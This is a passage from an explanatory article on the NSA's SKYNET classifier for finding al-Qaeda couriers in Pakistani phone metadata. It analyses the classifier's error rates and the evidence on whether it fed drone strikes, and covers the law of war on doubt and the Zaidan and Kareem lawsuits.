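That calculation is too generous, because the people close to suspects include couriers' relatives, drivers and business partners, who may take the same roads and call the same towns. The classifier is therefore more likely to flag them by mistake than to flag a random Pakistani. If their false alarm rate were ten times higher, at 1.8%, the classifier would flag about 360 innocent people's phones along with the 25 couriers', and precision would fall to between 6% and 7%. The NSA's test drew its comparison phones from the whole country, so it did not measure the false alarm rate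 among people close to suspects.

Danezis was right about the principle but seems to have misread the slide. He pointed to the table row marked "+ Anchory Selectors" as the key and called its figures "unreported". The table appears twice in the deck, first with that row empty and then, three slides later, with it filled in, so he may have been looking at the first version. The Anchory phones were extra training data and the population searched stayed the same, but he apparently took the row to mean a narrower population.

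Narrowing the search would also have defeated the purpose of the experiment, which was to find couriers with no link to anyone on file. SKYNET's travel queries were closer to what Danezis had in mind, since one of them looked for travelers one or two calls from a suspect.

### The list of 500

All the precision figures apply only if the NSA flagged every phone above a fixed score. In the full search, the researchers instead ranked the phones and looked at the top 500. This capped the number of mistakes at 500, whatever the false alarm rate, but it meant missing more couriers. Five hundred phones are 0.0009% of 55 million, so the cutoff was nearly nine times as strict as the 0.008% threshold, which already missed half the couriers.

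The held-out test was too small to show how many couriers would make a list of the country's 500 top-ranked phones. Each of the test's 100,000 random phones represents 550 in the full population, so the entire list corresponds to less than one phone in the test.

For the classifier with the Anchory examples, the held-out test suggests that none of the seven couriers would have reached the top 500 in the full population. The mean reciprocal rank was 1/14, so the seven couriers' reciprocal ranks add up to 0.5. A courier in first place would have contributed 1, so at least one random phone outranked all of them. If the median courier came ninth, as the false alarm rate implies, four couriers were in the top nine, and the best of them ranked no higher than sixth. Five random phones ahead of him would correspond to about 2,750 in the full population. If there were hundreds more couriers to find,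 some of those might have reached the top 500.

The 21 tasked phones, 4.2% of the list, do not settle the dispute. The share of couriers could be lower, since a tasked phone need not be a courier's, or higher, since some untasked phones could have belonged to couriers nobody had noticed. A crude search for people who often traveled between Waziristan and Lahore would probably also have found more tasked phones than a random selection would, since the NSA was watching many people in the tribal areas.

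Some of the 21 may have been training examples. Phones from intelligence reports about couriers were likely to be tasked, and a random forest gives high scores to the examples it learned from. The researchers may have removed the training examples before counting, but the slides don't show whether they did.

Robbins thought the results were good for a preliminary experiment. He called the 0.008% rate "a pretty good achievement" with so few confirmed couriers to learn from, and pointed out that a program that labeled everyone innocent would be more than 99.99% accurate. He agreed that a kill list based on such a classifier would be terrible, but saw no evidence that the NSA had made one.

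This is mostly fair as a judgment of the experiment. The forest cut the false alarm rate to 0.18%, from 20% for the best centroid detector, and that result does not depend on the doubtful Anchory examples. But the researchers compared the forest only with random guessing and with a detector that barely worked. They did not report a comparison with the travel queries their colleagues were already running, so the slides can't show whether machine learning added anything to those queries. Robbins himself asked how well anyone can evaluate a classifier when the true status of so many people in the data is unknown.

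### Unusual behavior as grounds for suspicion

The phone records and the code remain secret, so outside researchers cannot rerun the test. Later scholarship has asked broader questions. In *Governing others*, an international relations article that draws on the SKYNET slides, Aradau and Blanke (2017) argue that security agencies using big data have changed what it means to be a suspect. They say the threatening "other" used to be an enemy or a dangerously abnormal person, and is now an anomaly, a data point that stands out from the rest. They trace this idea through techniques that pick out isolated "dots", sudden "spikes" in activity and "nodes" in a network.

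The courier classifier fits this account only in part. An anomaly detector flags whatever is rare, while the NSA's random forest scored phones by their resemblance to those of known couriers. A phone with unusual habits that no known courier shared would have received a low score. But training also required examples of normal behavior, so the researchers drew phones at random and assumed that their owners were innocent, and one of the traits that set the couriers apart was that they traveled more than most Pakistanis. Aradau and Blanke's argument applies more directly to SKYNET's travel searches, which included checks for swapped SIM cards, phones that were often off and phones that only received calls. Each of these habits is unusual but legal, and has many innocent explanations.

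## Whether SKYNET led to killings: evidence, law and the courts, 2014 to 2026

The United States has used phone metadata to find and kill people, and a former NSA director has said so publicly. No published document links any of those deaths to SKYNET.

### Metadata in drone strikes

In February 2014, fifteen months before it published the SKYNET slides, The Intercept reported that the NSA relied mainly on metadata analysis and phone tracking to locate targets for drone strikes. According to the American news program Democracy Now!, the report also alleged that US forces had fired without knowing whether the person carrying a tracked phone or SIM card was the intended target. The report's main source was a former drone operator from the military's Joint Special Operations Command, according to the blog Geographical Imaginations. But the CIA ran the drone campaign in Pakistan, so the operator's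 experience may not reflect how strikes there worked.

The report also concerned a later step than SKYNET, which was meant to find people nobody had noticed yet. That step was locating people the government had already chosen. Schneier, in *Finding People's Locations Based on Their Activities in Cyberspace*, treated the report as an account of how the NSA does this through people's electronic activity.

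Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA from 1999 to 2005 and the CIA from 2006 to 2009, said in a debate at Johns Hopkins University, "We kill people based on metadata," then added, "But that's not what we do with this metadata." *Experts discuss issues of privacy and security* (Jeffery, 2014) shows that the debate took place on 1 April 2014, though many accounts date the remark to May, when ABC News' *Ex-NSA Chief* (2014) and other outlets reported it. By "this metadata" Hayden apparently meant Americans' phone records, so his denial did not cover records from countries such as Pakistan. He didn't explain how metadata contributed to decisions to kill, and he had left the CIA three years before the courier experiment.

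The NSA assisted both before and after a strike that killed Hassan Ghul, an al-Qaeda operative, in the Pakistani town of Mir Ali. Techdirt's *Latest Snowden Leak Shows NSA's Involvement In US Drone-Based Assassination Program* (2013) quoted an account of the strike, which targeted "an individual believed to be" Ghul. Signals intelligence confirmed only later that the strike had killed him. No published account connects it to SKYNET.

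The United States also killed people whose names it did not know. In what officials called signature strikes, it attacked people because their behavior looked like that of militants. Hayden has written that the intelligence for these strikes "always had multiple threads and deep history". In a PBS interview, he confirmed that the same chapter describes an operation that got the wrong one-legged man. Signature strikes are relevant to SKYNET because the program scored selectors, which the NSA can follow without knowing who uses them. But if Hayden's account of the intelligence is accurate, a phone's travel pattern was not enough on its own for a strike.

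### The dead in Pakistan

The best-known count for Pakistan is in the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Infographic* (2016), which covers every strike the British newsroom had recorded there since the first, in June 2004. The Obama administration released its own figures in the same month as the *Infographic*, in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016).

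| Source | Area | Period | Strikes | All deaths | Civilian or non-combatant deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | Pakistan | June 2004 to July 2016 | 423 | 2,499–4,001 | 424–966 |
| ODNI | All countries except Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria | January 2009 to December 2015 | 473 | 2,436–2,697 | 64–116 |

These totals are not comparable. The government left out the Bush years and did not name the countries, though according to Long War Journal's *US government releases data on ‘counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities’* (2016), they probably included Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and Libya. Zenko, in *Questioning Obama’s Drone Deaths Data*, had to presume that the figures covered both CIA and military strikes.

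ODNI did offer a fairer comparison, acknowledging that outside organizations' estimates for the same years and places ranged from more than 200 to slightly more than 900 non-combatant deaths. The low end was about three times the government's, and the high end nearly eight times. ODNI attributed the gap partly to terrorist propaganda in local media and partly to intelligence that outsiders lack. But some of that intelligence dates from before the strike. If phone records had led analysts to mistake a man for a militant, the same records might have led reviewers to count him as a combatant after his death.

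When the number of strikes in Pakistan reached 400, Common Dreams (2014) reported that the Bureau could find fewer than 4% of the dead named as al-Qaeda members in available records. The rest were not necessarily civilians, because many may have belonged to other armed groups, and many others had not been identified outside the US government.

### From a score to a kill list

Ars Technica's February 2016 article suggested that SKYNET's output might feed a "final kill list". Martin Robbins replied in The Guardian that there was "zero evidence" of this. He added that using a program that looked for couriers in this way would make little sense, because "you don't blow up your leads".

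The hunt for bin Laden supports him. If the CIA had killed Abu Ahmad al-Kuwaiti as soon as it found him, he could not have led it to the compound in Abbottabad. Hayden said something similar about the NSA at the Johns Hopkins debate: "We don't just listen to bad guys, we listen to interesting guys."

A courier who was useful as a lead could still be killed later. US forces shot al-Kuwaiti dead in the raid that killed bin Laden. The government's criteria for counting someone as a combatant, which ODNI published with its figures, include "carrying out or giving orders" within an armed group and doing work like that of a country's soldiers. Armies have messengers, so an al-Qaeda courier could well meet these criteria. American policy did not rule out killing couriers, though Robbins was right that it would often be foolish.

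The ranking is better evidence against direct use. Its high scorers included Zaidan and, according to The Intercept, members of Pakistan's intelligence service. Such a list could not have served as a kill list unless someone checked each name, and according to the slides, analysts were assigned to review the output of the travel searches.

An indirect link is more plausible. An analyst might notice a high-scoring phone and have the NSA put it under surveillance. The collected calls might persuade other officials that the owner was a militant, and the NSA might track the phone for a strike, a practice The Intercept reported in 2014. SKYNET would have contributed to a death without producing a kill list, though several people would have had the chance to stop the process. Neither slide deck shows what happened with any phone after the analysts' review.

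Nobody has traced a strike to a SKYNET score, but if a score had started an investigation that ended in a killing, the public would probably not know. The government rarely reveals the intelligence behind a particular strike, and ODNI's summary "does not address specific incidents".

The death counts are evidence against Ars Technica's headline, which said that SKYNET "may be killing thousands of innocent people". Airwars' *Strikes in Pakistan*, which carries the Bureau's full data, lists at most 969 civilians among 2,515 to 4,026 dead. Those figures cover every recorded American drone strike in the country, including strikes from years before the courier experiment. Even 2,000 innocent deaths would be about half of the highest estimate for everyone killed. Some people the Bureau did not count as civilians may have been innocent, but for the headline to be right, there would have to be a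 very large number of them, and SKYNET would have to have chosen them.

### Doubt and the law of war

Even a small part in targeting would raise the question of how sure an attacker must be that someone is not a civilian, which Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* discussed in 2016. The article said it was unlikely that officials chose targets from SKYNET's results alone, and that metadata was probably one source among several. It found no particular reason for the law to treat a classifier differently from an informant, who can also be wrong. In its view, the important question was how much weight the people in charge gave the result.

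The law of war protects civilians from attack unless they take a direct part in hostilities, which depends largely on what they do. Metadata mostly shows their contacts and patterns of behavior. A Just Security article raised the concern that association with suspects would, over time, replace participation as the test. Among the couriers SKYNET looked for, a man who carries orders for an attack may be taking part in hostilities, while a man who carries family letters probably isn't, yet their phone records could show the same trips from Peshawar to Lahore.

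Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". The United States is not a party to the protocol, as Lawfare notes, and it mainly governs wars between states. The International Committee of the Red Cross, cited by Just Security, found that many states object to a strict reading of the rule and that states have hardly addressed doubt in wars against armed groups. According to Lawfare, nobody claims that the slightest doubt forbids an attack, but at some level of doubt a decision to attack can no longer be in good faith.

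When the SKYNET dispute began, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual rejected the rule. The original 2015 text quoted the protocol and then asserted that "no legal presumption of civilian status exists", according to *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a post from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war center at West Point. Commanders had to decide in good faith on the information they had. The December 2016 edition kept this position, according to another Lieber Institute post.

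The Pentagon reversed itself in July 2023. Commanders now "must presume" that a person is protected from attack unless the available information indicates otherwise, though a Lieber Institute post points out that a footnote qualifies this. The Pentagon's announcement mentioned a new section on checking that targets are lawful, and assured commanders that they could still act at "the speed of relevance". Another Lieber Institute post objects that the manual doesn't specify how much information is enough to overcome the presumption.

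A SKYNET match alone should not be enough to justify killing someone, since about nine in ten matches would be wrong even on favorable assumptions about the number of couriers. It is harder to judge a match combined with other evidence, such as an informant's tip and a visit to a suspect's house. Under the manual, the commander decides such cases in good faith.

Just Security's other concern was that the military put far more resources into identifying targets than into verifying who was a civilian. A Pentagon program that began in 2022, Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response, partly corrected this by calling for planners to map the civilians in an area before an attack and analyze the risks to them. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the program in 2025. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection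 program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that the military killed hundreds of noncombatants between gutting the program and August 2026, and that the backlash might lead to a partial restoration.

When a strike goes wrong, it may be hard to hold anyone responsible. Suppose a researcher trains a classifier, an analyst marks a phone as interesting, another analyst reads its messages, an official approves the target and a pilot fires. Each can reasonably attribute the mistake to the others' work. Just Security argued that these layers of review, which defenders of the drone program present as a safeguard, also make it difficult to find the point where a mistake became a violation of the law.

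Just Security also compared SKYNET with autonomous weapons. If officials accepted the program's choices uncritically, a computer would in effect have selected the victim, even though a person would still fire the missile. This comparison fits only if SKYNET's analysts approved nearly everything they saw, and the slides don't show whether they did.

### Zaidan and Kareem in court

Zaidan sued the US government in March 2017 together with Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist working in Syria. Both believed they were on the kill list, the informal name for the list of people the United States had approved for killing or capture. Zaidan argued that his reporting had caused SKYNET to identify him as a potential terrorist, and that SKYNET had put him on the list. The complaint described the program as analyzing writings and social media posts as well as calls and travel, but the slides show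 only phone records.

The government argued that Zaidan could not rely on a leaked document that might still be classified, even though anyone could read it online. Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington rejected this argument in June 2018. The government's precedent concerned former employees who had signed secrecy agreements, and nobody suggested that Zaidan had learned of SKYNET by working for the United States. He could cite the document, though the government could still dispute how much it proved.

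Zaidan still lost, because he lacked standing. A plaintiff in federal court must show an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government apparently did not dispute that being on the kill list would be an injury. The question was therefore whether Zaidan had plausibly alleged that he was on it.

Collyer assumed that Zaidan was on a SKYNET list of potential terrorists. But to conclude that he was also on the kill list, she wrote, she would have to suppose that everyone on the SKYNET list was on it too, "for which there is no evidence of fact or logic". Zaidan had not identified anyone on SKYNET's list whom the United States had attacked. Collyer accepted that the two lists might be correlated, but found that nothing in the complaint made this more than speculation.

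The court ruled only on the complaint and did not decide whether SKYNET played a part in targeting. Zaidan had no chance to demand documents or question officials, and the evidence he needed, if it exists, is in the government's files. He did not appeal, according to *Kareem v. Haspel* (Henderson, 2021), the later ruling on Kareem's appeal.

Kareem's claim did not depend on SKYNET. He said that five airstrikes had narrowly missed him in Syria in the summer of 2016, including two on his news organization's office and one that destroyed a vehicle near his own. Collyer found it plausible that the United States had targeted him and let his constitutional claims proceed. The government offered to consider a written submission from him, but he declined and asked to see its information so he could rebut it.

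The government then invoked the state secrets privilege, which allows it to withhold evidence that could endanger national security. Collyer ruled on the case, *Kareem v. Haspel*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in September 2019. She called Kareem's need for the information "unquestionably strong" but held that the privilege was absolute. Telling him whether he was a target could help him evade an attack and could expose intelligence sources. Without that information he could not prove his case, so Collyer dismissed it. She had read classified statements from the acting defense secretary and the director of national intelligence, but she did not reveal in her opinion whether Kareem was a target.

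The appeals court replaced this decision in January 2021 with a narrower one. Judge Karen Henderson wrote that Kareem had never had standing, because the complaint gave no plausible reason to believe that any of the strikes was both American and aimed at him. Several countries' forces were fighting in Syria that summer, and Henderson thought the Syrian government or its allies were more likely to have carried out the attacks. Kareem's lawyer had also conceded that nobody could be certain one of the weapons was a Hellfire, a missile that American drones carry. Henderson wrote that the facts did not "eliminate the possibility" that the United States had targeted Kareem, but that this possibility was not enough to give him standing.

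The appeals court therefore never decided whether the government could use the state secrets privilege to stop such a case. The Supreme Court declined to hear Kareem's appeal in November 2021 and gave no reason, according to *US Supreme Court rejects journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem’s ‘kill list’ lawsuit* (2021), by the human rights group Reprieve. Jennifer Gibson of Reprieve said this "effectively greenlights" continued secrecy about the program. But a refusal to hear an appeal does not legally endorse the lower court's ruling, and this one left open whether the United States had ever targeted Kareem.
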